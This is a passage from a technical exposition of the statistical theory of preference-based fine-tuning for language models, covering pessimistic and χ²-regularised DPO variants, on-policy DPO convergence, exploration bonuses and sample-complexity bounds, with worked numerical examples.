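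For a policy π that gives one response per prompt, let t_π be the average over prompts of φ(x, π(x)) − v, where v is a fixed reference vector. Ignoring the length limit on w, the lowest value is

t_π·ŵ − ρ · √(t_π·(Σ + λI)⁻¹t_π).

The square root is the policy's coverage number, which is large if t_π points in a direction that the data hardly cover. Pessimism therefore penalises the policy in proportion to the uncertainty about its reward.

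In the example, let n = 10,000, v = 0 and ρ = 4/√n = 0.04, which is about two standard errors for evenly matched pairs. The table shows the typical result when a2 wins its comparison with a3.

| Response | Fitted reward | Penalty | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| a2 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The pessimistic policy picks a4, the best response. No comparison in the data includes a4, but its features differ from a3's exactly as a1's differ from a2's, and there are 9,999 comparisons of a1 with a2. With fewer comparisons, the policy might pick a3, whose reward is only 0.1 lower.

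The general theorem is as follows. For any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's reward gap against the policy that always gives the best response is at most

2ρ · √(t·(Σ + λI)⁻¹t),

where t is the vector t_π of that best policy. The proof is short. Write V(π) for the true expected reward of π, measured relative to v, and V_low(π) for its lowest value over W. With probability at least 1 − δ the set W contains w*, so V_low(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy. Let π̂ be the pessimistic policy and π_c the comparison policy. Then

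V(π̂) ≥ V_low(π̂) ≥ V_low(π_c) ≥ V(π_c) − 2ρ · (coverage number of π_c).

The second inequality holds because π̂ maximises V_low. The last one holds because w* and the worst weights for π_c are each within ρ of ŵ.

Only the coverage of π_c appears in the result. For a greedy policy, the same argument would also need the coverage of π̂. Since π̂ isn't known in advance, a guarantee for it requires assuming that the data cover every policy.

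The coverage number is at most the length of t divided by √s_min, where s_min is the minimum eigenvalue, but it can be much smaller. In the example this limit is √n, or 100 for n = 10,000, while the coverage number of a4 is √(n/(n − 1)), or almost exactly 1. (The paper prints n/(n − 1) without the square root.) Zhu and colleagues add that π_c can be any policy, not only the best one. If the data cover the best policy poorly but another good policy well, the pessimistic policy is still nearly as good as that other policy.

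### The reference vector

Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, so a penalty on the uncertainty of a single response's reward can be needlessly infinite. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so Σ has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the first feature. With v = 0 and λ close to zero, the coverage number of either response is enormous, even though the first feature does not affect which is better. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature, and neither coverage number then exceeds 1.

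Subtracting v shifts the true rewards of all policies equally, but it can change which policy the pessimistic rule picks. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v, which works badly in their own four-response example. The most common vector there is a2's, because a2 appears in every comparison. With this choice, a3 and a4 each have a penalty of about 4, so the rule always picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1 at every sample size. The greedy policy makes that mistake only 27% of the time. The theorem still holds, because the coverage number of a4 relative to a2 is about √n.

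A safer choice for v is the average feature vector under π0, which makes the coverage number of π0 zero. If the search includes randomised policies, the theorem with π0 as the comparison policy then guarantees that the pessimistic policy earns at least as much reward as π0, with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A lower bound that matches

No method can improve much on this in the worst case. Let Λ ≥ 2 be a limit on the coverage number of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that for d > 6 and n at least a constant times dΛ², there is a feature map for which every method has, on some problem within the limit, a reward gap of at least a constant times

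Λ · √(d/n).

The upper bound has the same form apart from the curvature factor 1/γ.

The hard problems have d/3 prompts with three responses each, the first of which is a baseline. Annotators often compare the second response with the baseline, but compare the third with it in only a fraction 2/Λ² of cases. At each prompt, the third response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. If the difference is of order Λ√(d/n), each prompt has too few labels to determine which is better, so any method gets a constant fraction of the prompts wrong.

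### What the KL penalty changes

DPO keeps its policy near π0 when β is large, so it isn't greedy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis justifies the KL penalty in systems such as InstructGPT, where the penalty is a practical substitute for a confidence set that nobody can compute for a neural network.

Increasing β is a crude substitute for pessimism. In the four-response example, a uniform π0 has an expected reward of −0.45. If a2 wins its comparison with a3, the DPO policy's expected reward is −0.74 for β = 1 and −0.48 for β = 10. The larger β reduces this loss only by keeping the policy close to π0 in all directions, including the one that the data cover well.

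That example is unfavourable partly because the pairs do not come from π0. Suppose they do, and that rewards lie between 0 and R. Let C_max(π) be the largest ratio of π to π0 over all prompts and responses. By the bound used earlier for choosing pairs, C_max(π*) is at most e^(R/β). It is therefore finite, so the data include every response that π* can give if n is large enough. But it can be very large, since the bound is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The ratio comes near this bound only for a response that has a high reward and is very rare under π0, because the ratio also can't exceed 1/π0(y|x).

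### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. Their analysis uses Bradley-Terry preferences over pairs from π0. It measures the coverage of a policy by

C_avg(π) = average of π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over responses drawn from π,

which is at most C_max(π). Up to a constant and a scale factor, this is the χ²-divergence between the two policies.

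C_avg determines how far errors in the reward carry over to a new policy. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward over responses from π0, after subtracting the average error at each prompt. In the linear model, e is the data norm of ŵ − w* over future pairs, divided by √2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated reward advantage of π over π0 is at most e√C_avg(π). For any β > 0,

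e√C_avg(π) ≤ β · C_avg(π) + e²/(4β).

Subtracting β · C_avg(π) from the fitted reward therefore gives a lower bound on the true expected reward, up to a constant that is the same for all policies. Maximising the difference is a form of pessimism. By the same three-step argument, the reward gap against a policy π_c is at most 2e√C_avg(π_c) if β = e/(2√C_avg(π_c)). In the linear model this bound is of order (1/γ) · √(C_avg(π_c) · d/n) and contains no eigenvalue.

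A KL penalty can't replace the χ² penalty here. By Jensen's inequality, C_avg(π) is at least e^KL(π‖π0), so the uncertainty grows at least exponentially in the KL divergence while the KL penalty grows linearly. Suppose n = 10,000 and π0 gives some response once in 20,000 draws, so the data contain it about once. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of 9.9 and a C_avg of 20,000. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.99, which a single lucky label could outweigh, while the χ² penalty is 2,000.

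The resulting method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y|x)/π0(y|x), χPO has

z + log z.

χPO replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with the derivative of a combined penalty, χ² plus KL, and limits the logit to the range from −2R to 2R. The DPO derivation requires the reward to be a function of the policy. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because a pure χ² penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and this requirement then fails.

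If the policy class comes from a set of bounded reward functions, χPO fits the same reward as DPO, by the same maximum-likelihood step. With linear features, both methods therefore have the same ŵ and differ only in how they turn it into a policy. The optimal χPO policy's ratio to π0 is at most of order 1 + R/β, instead of e^(R/β) under the KL penalty. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and a response with probability 1% under π0 has reward 1, while all others have reward 0. The optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the rare response 99.6% of the time, and the optimal χPO policy gives it 8.7% of the time. This caution lowers the expected reward if the high reward is real, so β has to fall as n grows.

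With β tuned to the comparison policy, Huang and colleagues bound the reward gap by a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C_avg(π_c) · log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V bounds the reward differences they imply. The class must contain the optimal policy under the combined penalty. That policy is not log-linear even when the reward is linear. The best β depends on C_avg(π_c), which is unknown. If β is chosen without knowing C_avg(π_c), the bound contains C_avg(π_c) instead of its square root.

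To show that DPO can do much worse than χPO, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two prompts. At one prompt, two responses each have probability 1/(2n) under π0. One is excellent and the other is worthless. In large samples, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and DPO may then fit a reward that ranks the worthless response higher. If β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO then favours that response, and its loss does not shrink as n grows. If β is larger, the policy stays too close to π0 at the other prompt, and the loss is of order 1/log n. χPO's loss is of order 1/√n. For n = 1,000,000, 1/log n is 0.07 and 1/√n is 0.001.

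In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Huang and colleagues compared win rates for the two methods.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far less sensitive to a small β or to long training. Comparing the methods at equal β flatters it, however, because the same β gives a stronger penalty when the χ² term is present. At the best setting for each, the difference is 0.7 percentage points, less than the standard error of either figure.

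### Sharp rates for the regularised gap

DPO does worse in the two-prompt problem partly because the comparison ignores the KL penalty, so any bias due to β counts as error. If β is fixed and the aim is to maximise the regularised objective, this bias disappears and faster rates are possible.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when the learner sees a noisy numerical score for each response from π0 instead of a comparison. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. The method fits the reward by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's estimated reward to get r_low, and returns the policy proportional to π0 · exp(r_low/β).

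The analysis starts from a bound on the regularised gap,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · average of (r_low − r*)² over responses from π_mid,

where π_mid is the optimal policy for some reward between r* and r_low. Earlier proofs had to assume that the data cover every policy, because π_mid is unknown. Pessimism makes this unnecessary. If r_low never exceeds r*, moving from r* towards r_low takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error under π_mid is therefore no larger than under π*, and only the coverage of π* matters.

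For sufficiently small ε, a regularised gap of ε requires at most about

D² · log N/(βε)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. N measures the size of the reward class, and log N is roughly d for linear rewards. In that case D² is the average of φ·M⁻¹φ over responses from π*, where M is the average of φφᵀ under π0. It is at most d · C_max(π*).

The trace bound of Han and colleagues has the same 1/n rate and also depends only on the coverage of π*, without using pessimism. It applies only once n is large enough for the estimate to be accurate in every identifiable direction, and π_mid is then close to π* anyway.

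Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let C be a limit on C_max(π*), between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), with β below about 0.36. For small ε, every method needs at least a constant times

min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) · C · log N

samples on some problem. When the target gap ε is smaller than β, the first term in the minimum is smaller. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000. The upper and lower bounds do not quite match, because they measure coverage differently and the upper bound covers only the first term. An appendix extends the results to Bradley-Terry preferences, with a version of D² defined on pairs.

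With a χ² penalty instead of KL, the required number of samples no longer depends on coverage, and pessimism is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues explain that the χ² penalty keeps both the learned and the optimal policy close to π0, where the data are. However, this result compares the learned policy only with the best policy under the χ² penalty, which may itself have low reward, as with the rare response that χPO gave only 8.7% of the time.

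Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close the remaining difference for the tabular case, again with numerical rewards. For P prompts with K responses each, they prove that the best achievable gap is

PKC/(βn) if β is above √(PKC/n), and √(PKC/n) if it is below,

up to logarithmic factors. A gap of ε therefore takes about PKC · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) samples, as both an upper and a lower bound. The method that achieves it subtracts from each response's average score an amount proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of times the data contain that response. This requires the same prompts and responses to recur, which they seldom do in language data.

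The factor K is surprising when β is small, because the corresponding rate without a KL penalty does not contain it. The factor compensates for the smaller C that the KL-regularised optimum has when several responses are tied for best. Suppose 33 of 99 responses, all equally likely under π0, are tied for best. A policy that always gives one of them has a ratio to π0 of 99. The KL-regularised optimum spreads its probability equally over the 33, so its ratio is at most 3, however small β is.

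Ji and colleagues also cite a result for preference data by Wu and colleagues, who use no pessimism. Wu and colleagues fit the reward and plug it into the formula for the optimal policy, as DPO does implicitly. The gap still shrinks as 1/n, but the bound contains e^(1/β) instead of the coverage of π*. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, even if π* is so close to π0 that C is 2.

### When another model wrote the responses

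The penalties above rely on the ratio of the policy to π0 because π0 generated the data. Public preference data often come from other sources. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI does not release. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, PEPO.

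PEPO splits the preference data into L parts and trains a separate policy on each. It uses the DPO loss with a positive amount added to the logit, so a smaller reward difference is enough to explain a win. Each policy implies a reward β log(π/π0), up to a constant for each prompt. PEPO fixes the constant by subtracting the average implied reward over responses in the other parts of the data, which serves the same purpose as the vector v of Zhu and colleagues. For each response, PEPO then takes the lowest reward that any of the L policies implies. Where the data are thin, the policies tend to disagree, so the lowest value is well below the average.

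The final policy is proportional to π0 · exp(r_min/β), where r_min is this lowest reward. Nobody can compute its normaliser for a language model, but rejection sampling avoids the need to. One of the L policies proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the other policies make it. The more the policies disagree about a prompt, the more proposals this takes. (The paper's acceptance ratio can exceed one, because it omits the proposing policy's own constant for the prompt. Including that constant corrects the error.)

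For P prompts and K responses, the bound on the regularised gap against any policy π_c is, up to logarithms and powers of R, the smaller of

√(C_avg · e^R · PK²/n) and C_max · e^R · PK²/(βn),

where both coverage numbers now compare π_c with the unknown policy that wrote the responses. Unlike for χPO, nobody needs to know the coverage in advance to get its square root in the first expression. The dependence on K is worse, since the tabular version of the χPO bound has PK in place of PK².

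The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels, rewards between 0 and R, and a separate free parameter for every prompt and response, so it does not cover linear features. It also assumes that repeated comparisons of the same pair are split evenly among the L parts, but in a typical data set each pair appears once, so only one policy is trained on it. For 1,000 prompts with 10 responses each and δ = 5%, the theorem requires L = 51 policies, whereas two or three were enough in the experiments of Barla and colleagues.

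Those experiments trained on UltraFeedback and used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, PEPO won 76% of comparisons with the starting model and χPO won 71%. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87% and 83%. All these figures use the best number of training passes for each method. PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so further training cannot start from its result.

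Pessimism can also leave an error that more unlabelled data does not remove. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one part of the labelled data to fit a first policy and another, the calibration set, to construct a range of plausible reward differences for each pair. It then trains the final policy on unlabelled pairs by maximising the expected log-likelihood under the least favourable value in each range. If the range for a pair runs from 0.5 to 1.5, an unconstrained fit gives 0.5, even if the true difference is 1. The paper's lower bound for Bradley-Terry preferences shows that such a bias can persist as the number of unlabelled pairs grows, if the calibration set stays the same size.

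## Collecting new comparisons from the updated policy

Pessimism limits the damage from gaps in a fixed data set but does not fill them. If annotators are still available, a developer can instead sample new responses from the policy DPO has just trained, have annotators compare them, and train again. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this procedure, called on-policy DPO, for Bradley-Terry labels and log-linear policies.

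Each round draws n prompts, samples two responses to each from the current policy and collects the labels. It then minimises the DPO loss on the new batch alone, with π0 as the reference policy in every round. If each round used the previous policy as the reference instead, K error-free rounds would produce the policy proportional to π0 · exp(K · r*/β), which is the optimum for a KL weight of β/K.

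From here on, θ0 = 0, features have length at most 1, and θ* lies within a distance B of zero, so B limits how far the target policy π* can be from π0. The theorems measure distance in the p-norm, with p between 1 (the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates) and 2 (the Euclidean norm).

### Coverage around the target

Kim and colleagues measure coverage with the relative condition number of Chowdhury and colleagues, but with the current policy π in place of π0. The coverage ratio of π is

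the largest value, over all directions v, of (v·Σ_π* v)/(v·Σ_π v).

As before, Σ_π is the covariance of the features under π, centred separately for each prompt. The coverage ratio changes from round to round because the sampling policy does. Let C(r) be the largest coverage ratio of any policy whose parameter is within distance r of θ*. Then C(0) = 1 and C(r) ≤ e^(2r).

Kim and colleagues also assume that the minimum eigenvalue of Σ_π*, written s* here, is positive. The further assumption that √C(r) is convex in r is harmless because the proof still works with e^(2r) in place of C(r).

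### A lower bound for pairs from the reference policy

Suppose all n pairs are independent draws from π0. Kim and colleagues prove that for every estimator there is a target policy for which the expected error of θ̂ in the 1-norm is at least a constant times

d · √(C(B)/n),

and the expected KL divergence from π̂ to π* is at least a constant times the smaller of C(B)/n and 1/d². For p > 1, the bound on the parameter error is of order √(d · C(B)/n). The parameter bounds stop growing once they reach order 1.

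The hard problem for p = 1 has one prompt and d + 1 responses. π0 gives d of them a probability of e^(1−B) each and nearly always picks the remaining one. This common response has a much lower reward than the rare ones, so the target policy is close to uniform. The candidate targets differ only in small changes, up or down, to the parameters of the rare responses. Only comparisons that include a rare response help distinguish the candidates, and these make up a fraction of about 2d · e^(1−B) of the pairs. The bound then follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can pick the right candidate from limited information.

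C(B) is of order e^B in this problem, so it grows exponentially with the distance between π0 and the target. It is the worst coverage ratio of any policy within that distance. The coverage ratio of π0 is smaller by a factor of order d, so the bound on the KL divergence is in effect d/n times that ratio. With the Euclidean norm, C(B) grows faster, as e^(1.41B)/d. The hard problem then needs only one rare response, which is why the bound depends less on d.

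The proof sets β = 1. For a smaller β, the same change in θ changes the rewards less, so the labels carry less information about θ and the required n grows by a factor of 1/β². The bound does not apply when a developer generates many responses and chooses which pairs to label, because those pairs are no longer independent draws from π0.

### Eleven responses

In an example with β = 0.1, B = 10, one common response and ten rare ones, π0 gives each rare response a probability of 0.012%. The target policy gives all eleven responses the same probability, so the rare ones have a reward 0.9 higher than the common one. Only about one pair in 400 from π0 includes a rare response.

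After 15.8 million comparisons, the estimated difference in θ between two rare responses has a standard error of 0.5. The updated policy then gives every response a probability of roughly 9%, and about nine in ten of its pairs contain two different responses. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to reach smaller errors, assuming for simplicity that the updated policy covers the responses as well as π* does.

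| Standard error | All pairs from π0 | 15.8 million pairs from π0, then pairs from the updated policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.8 million | 15.8 million |
| 0.1 | 395 million | 16.2 million |
| 0.01 | 39.5 billion | 61 million |

With new sampling from the updated policy, later gains in accuracy require far fewer comparisons. The initial batch must still be just as large, because the rare responses first have to be found by drawing from π0.

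### Why one good batch improves the next

The general argument bounds the error after one round in terms of the error before it. Suppose the current parameter is within r_k of θ*, and let u be the error after the next update.

- With high probability, the fitted preference probabilities have a mean squared error of at most order d/n, up to logarithms, over pairs from the current policy.
- The logistic function has a positive slope over the allowed range, so the implied reward differences are accurate too. This step costs a factor of e^(4βB), the square of the curvature factor.
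- The mean squared error in those reward differences is exactly 2β² · u·Σ_π u, where π is the current policy.
- By the definition of coverage, u·Σ_π u is at least u·Σ_π* u divided by C(r_k), and u·Σ_π* u is at least s* times the squared Euclidean length of u.

Together these steps give a new distance r_(k+1) with

r_(k+1)² = ξ · C(r_k), where ξ = (52 · e^(4βB) · d^(2/p)/(s*β²n)) · log(9βBKn/δ)

and K is the number of rounds. A smaller distance means a smaller C, which makes the next distance smaller still. For example, let C(r) = e^(2r) and B = 10, and let n be large enough that ξ = 10⁻⁸. The distance goes from 10 to 2.2, then to 0.0009 and then to 0.0001. After that it stays where it is, because C(r) can't fall below 1.

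If the initial batch is too small, the argument fails at the first round. With ξ = 10⁻⁶ in the same example, the bound on the distance after that round would be 22, which is worse than the initial bound of 10.

### The convergence theorem

Fix K, a failure probability δ and a shrink factor q, with δ and q between 0 and 1. Suppose that B and √C(B) are both at least a constant times 1/β. If n is large enough that

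ξ ≤ c · q²/(β² · C(B))

for a certain constant c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy after K rounds of n comparisons satisfies

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ max( e²ξ/q², B²q^(2K) ),

where ‖·‖ is the p-norm. Multiplying by β turns this into a bound on the regularised gap.

The term B²q^(2K) falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The term e²ξ/q² falls as 1/n and does not depend on coverage at the starting distance. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the offline bound, in which C(B) multiplies 1/n however large n is.

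The constants are too large to be useful for planning a budget. For the eleven responses with p = 2 and q = ½, the required batch size is 1.4 million times C(B), before including the logarithm and the constant c.

### How far the logarithm reaches

In Kim and colleagues' summary, on-policy DPO needs a total of C(B) · log(1/ε) labels and offline DPO needs C(B)/ε², a difference they call exponential. Here ε is the parameter error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖, not the KL divergence or the reward gap. The summary assumes β is of order 1/B, which keeps rewards bounded, and leaves out the factor d^(2/p)/s*.

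The fuller statement in their corollary is that on-policy DPO needs about

max( B²/ε², C(B) · log(B/ε) )

labels. The logarithmic count therefore holds only while B²/ε² is the smaller term, which means for ε above roughly B/√C(B). With B = 10 and C(B) = e¹⁰, this threshold is about 0.07. At ε = 0.1 the two terms are 10,000 and 101,000, so coverage dominates. At ε = 0.01 they are 1 million and 152,000, and from there on every halving of ε takes four times as many labels.

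More rounds at the same batch size would not help, because each update uses only its own batch and ξ depends on that batch's size.

No method of choosing pairs can avoid the 1/ε² term, because each binary label gives limited information. By the calculation behind the lower bound of Han and colleagues, the Fisher information matrix of one label has a trace of at most β² in this setting. This holds even if each pair is chosen using earlier labels, because the choice adds no information beyond those labels. After n labels, the total trace is at most nβ². The best case is to spread this information evenly over d directions. Even then, if the prior on θ* is broad, the van Trees inequality gives a mean squared Euclidean error of at least about d²/(β²n). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least order d²/(β²ε²) labels, which exceeds d/ε² whenever β is at most 1. *First-Order Information from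 Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) derives a similar limit for estimators that learn from noisy comparisons, with total information growing at most linearly in the number of comparisons.

For small ε, both methods need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², but on-policy sampling needs fewer by a large constant factor. In the table for eleven responses, this factor is 24 at an error of 0.1 and 650 at 0.01, and it levels off at about 880 as the error shrinks.

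This limit applies only to noisy labels. If a reward model supplied exact reward differences, about d suitable pairs would determine θ* exactly in the linear case, but any error in the reward model would carry over to the estimate.

The batches can differ in size. Kim and colleagues show that if C(r) grows faster than r² by some power of r, a large initial batch, a few shrinking ones and a final batch of order B²/ε² are enough. The total is then about the sum of the two largest batches, and the number of rounds depends on B but not on ε.

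### Targets that leave little to compare

Even if s* is positive, as assumed, it is close to zero when the target policy nearly always gives the same response, and the required batch size is then large. Suppose there are two responses with features 0 and 1 and rewards 0 and 1, π0 gives each a probability of one half, and β = 0.1. The target policy chooses the better response 99.995% of the time, so s* is 0.000045 and the factor 1/s* in the required batch size is about 22,000.

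Here on-policy sampling makes the data less informative. Half of the pairs from π0 contain both responses, but only one in 11,000 pairs from π* does. A batch of 1,000 pairs from π* has a 91% chance of containing no pair with both responses. The DPO loss on such a batch is the same for every θ, so the update could return any allowed parameter. Keeping the earlier batches would prevent this.

Near such a target, the policy hardly changes with θ, so even large parameter errors have little effect on it. The requirement on s* arises because the proof measures progress by the distance between parameters and uses that distance to control the coverage of the next policy.

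### Two rounds with a G-optimal design

Kim and colleagues remove the assumption on s* by changing how the algorithm samples. It still draws half of each batch from the current policy, but draws the other half from a fixed design that a developer can compute before any labelling.

The design is based on G-optimality, a criterion from the theory of experiments. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over all possible inputs. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, this largest variance, in suitable units, is exactly d, and the same design is also D-optimal. Preference data complicate matters because only differences between responses to the same prompt count. Kim and colleagues therefore build the design in stages:

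- For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest variance, with features measured from their average under that distribution.
- Using these centred features, find a G-optimal design over prompts and responses together, and keep only its distribution over prompts.
- Draw a prompt from this distribution, then draw both responses from that prompt's own design.

The result bounds the largest variance by d². It is an open question whether a better choice of prompts could reduce this to order d.

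The algorithm needs only two rounds. In the first, the half of the comparisons drawn from the design makes every predicted reward difference accurate enough that the probabilities under π̂ and π* differ by at most a constant factor. The updated policy therefore covers π*, regardless of how well π0 does. In the second round, the half drawn from the updated policy reduces the error in the directions that matter for π*.

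When β is of order 1/B and ε is at most of order 1/d, batches of order

dB²/ε²

are enough, up to logarithms, to bring √(u·Σ_π* u) below ε. Neither C(B) nor s* appears. The error measure is no longer the p-norm, however, but the one that determines the regularised gap (about β/2 times its square).

In the example with eleven responses, the design is the uniform distribution over all of them. Half of the opening batch is then as informative as draws from the target, and collecting the rare responses does not depend on π0 producing them.

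This is much harder for a language model. The design has to be computed separately for each prompt, which requires a maximum over every possible response, and annotators would have to compare strings that no reasonable model would generate. GSHF, an earlier method by Xiong and colleagues, also avoids dependence on coverage, but it needs at least order d rounds and a new exploration policy in each. Kim and colleagues do not test their two-round method experimentally.

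### Experiments with on-policy DPO

They do test ordinary on-policy DPO on two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1.4B summarised Reddit posts for five rounds with β = 0.1, and a reward model based on Pythia-6.9B supplied the labels. Offline DPO made five passes over the first round's data. GPT-5 mini judged the summaries. Over five runs, on-policy DPO clearly beat offline DPO, which levelled off early and began to worsen after one pass.

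The second task was general chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with β = 0.05, and the reward model ArmoRM labelled the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
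| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

The on-policy runs collected new labels in every round, while the offline runs reused one batch. On-policy DPO therefore received five times as many labels in the summarisation task, and some of its advantage may come from the extra labels rather than from better coverage. An offline run with the same number of labels from π0 would separate the two effects. The experiments also did not measure parameter error or coverage, so their results are consistent with the theory but do not test its rates.

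The chat experiments support the earlier point about the reference policy. REBEL, a method that fits reward differences directly, uses the previous policy as its reference. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A version that subtracts part of the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.1%.

### Gradient steps are not labels

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove very fast convergence, but they measure it in gradient steps. They give each response its own parameter and assume the exact gradient is available, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels. When pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses, the error in the reward differences after T steps is at most 0.588^T. Their proposed sampler lowers this bound to 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is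 about 0.0000002, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

The faster sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs that match a response the current policy favours, relative to π0, with one it disfavours. This weights each pair by the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope at the policy's implied reward difference. The weighting cancels the flatness of the logistic curve, which slows learning from lopsided pairs. With noisy gradients, a version of this sampler is guaranteed an error of at most 14 times the noise level. Reducing that noise takes more labels, so the number required again scales as 1/ε².

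### Exploration bonuses

On-policy DPO still depends on π0 to find good responses in the first place. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how badly this can go with only two responses. For any β below about 0.18, there is a π0 for which online DPO, with some constant probability, keeps a regularised gap of at least 1/8 for

½ · e^(1/(8β))

rounds of one comparison each. This is about six rounds for β = 0.05 but 134,000 for β = 0.01. The reason is the same as in the offline lower bound: π0 almost never gives the better response, and the policy cannot learn about a response it never samples. Kim and colleagues accept this limit, which is why their initial batch has to be so large.

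Xie and colleagues propose an alternative, XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from π0. The bonus lowers the probability of the responses from π0, so the policy shifts towards responses that are rarer in the data, unless the labels count against them. This approach is optimistic, whereas fixed data calls for pessimism. Optimism suits online collection because new labels correct the policy when it overestimates a response.

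The number of labels XPO needs for a regularised gap of G is of order

C_cov · log|Π|/G²,

up to logarithms and a factor exponential in the reward range. As in the bound for χPO, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C_cov measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all of them. It never exceeds the number of responses. In the eleven-response example C_cov is therefore at most 11, while π* gives the rare responses 737 times the probability that π0 does.

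Adding the bonus makes the loss non-convex, even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls. The guaranteed gap shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas the on-policy bound shrinks as 1/n once coverage is good. The bonus helps to find rare responses, but its guarantee offers no advantage in refining a policy that already gives them.

### When greedy sampling is enough

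A strong KL penalty can make the bonus unnecessary. Greedy sampling fits the reward to all the labels so far and samples from the optimal policy for that reward, without allowing for uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the regret of this method, the sum of the regularised gaps over T rounds, grows only as log T. This rate is consistent with the limit on information, because the regularised gap is quadratic in the parameter error. The gap can therefore fall as 1/t after t labels, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T.

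Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from such bounds. This quantity measures how often a class of reward functions can still produce surprising predictions after the learner has seen similar data, and it can be large for rich classes. For Bradley-Terry labels and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the regret is of order

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ),

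where N is the number of candidate reward functions. As in XPO, the current policy writes one response and π0 the other.

The proof uses the fact that the probabilities any two policies the algorithm could produce assign to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Data from any earlier round therefore cover every later policy. This is the same coverage argument as before, but it uses the worst-case ratio in every round and does not account for any improvement between rounds.

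The factor (1/β) · e^(2/β) is 7.4 for β = 1 and nearly 5 billion for β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues also analyse a method with an exploration bonus, whose bound replaces e^(2/β) · log T with the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling has a better guarantee than the bonus method when β is large and a worse one when β is small. In a simulation with numerical rewards, three prompts and three responses, run for 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling likewise had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret than the bonus method when the penalty was very weak.

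## What remains when the linear model is wrong

Choosing better pairs or collecting new ones makes the estimate of w* more accurate. If the true reward is not linear in the features, there is no w* to estimate. DPO still converges as labels accumulate, but its limit then depends on which pairs annotators compared.

### An omitted feature

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with some reward r*, linear or not. With unlimited labels, DPO minimises

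average over pairs of KL( σ(r* difference) ‖ σ(w·Δ) ),

where each term compares the true probability of a win with the fitted one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves this for any policy class, with the implied reward difference in place of w·Δ. Write w° for the minimiser. If r* is linear, w° = w* for any set of pairs that covers all directions. If not, w° is a compromise in which common pairs count for more than rare ones.

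For example, suppose a prompt has four responses, one for each combination of polite or rude and detailed or terse. Politeness adds 1 to the reward and detail adds 2, but the model has a feature only for politeness. A polite response beats a rude one 95% of the time if it is more detailed, and 27% of the time if it is less detailed. The model has to predict the same probability σ(w) in both cases, so w° is the log-odds of the average win rate.

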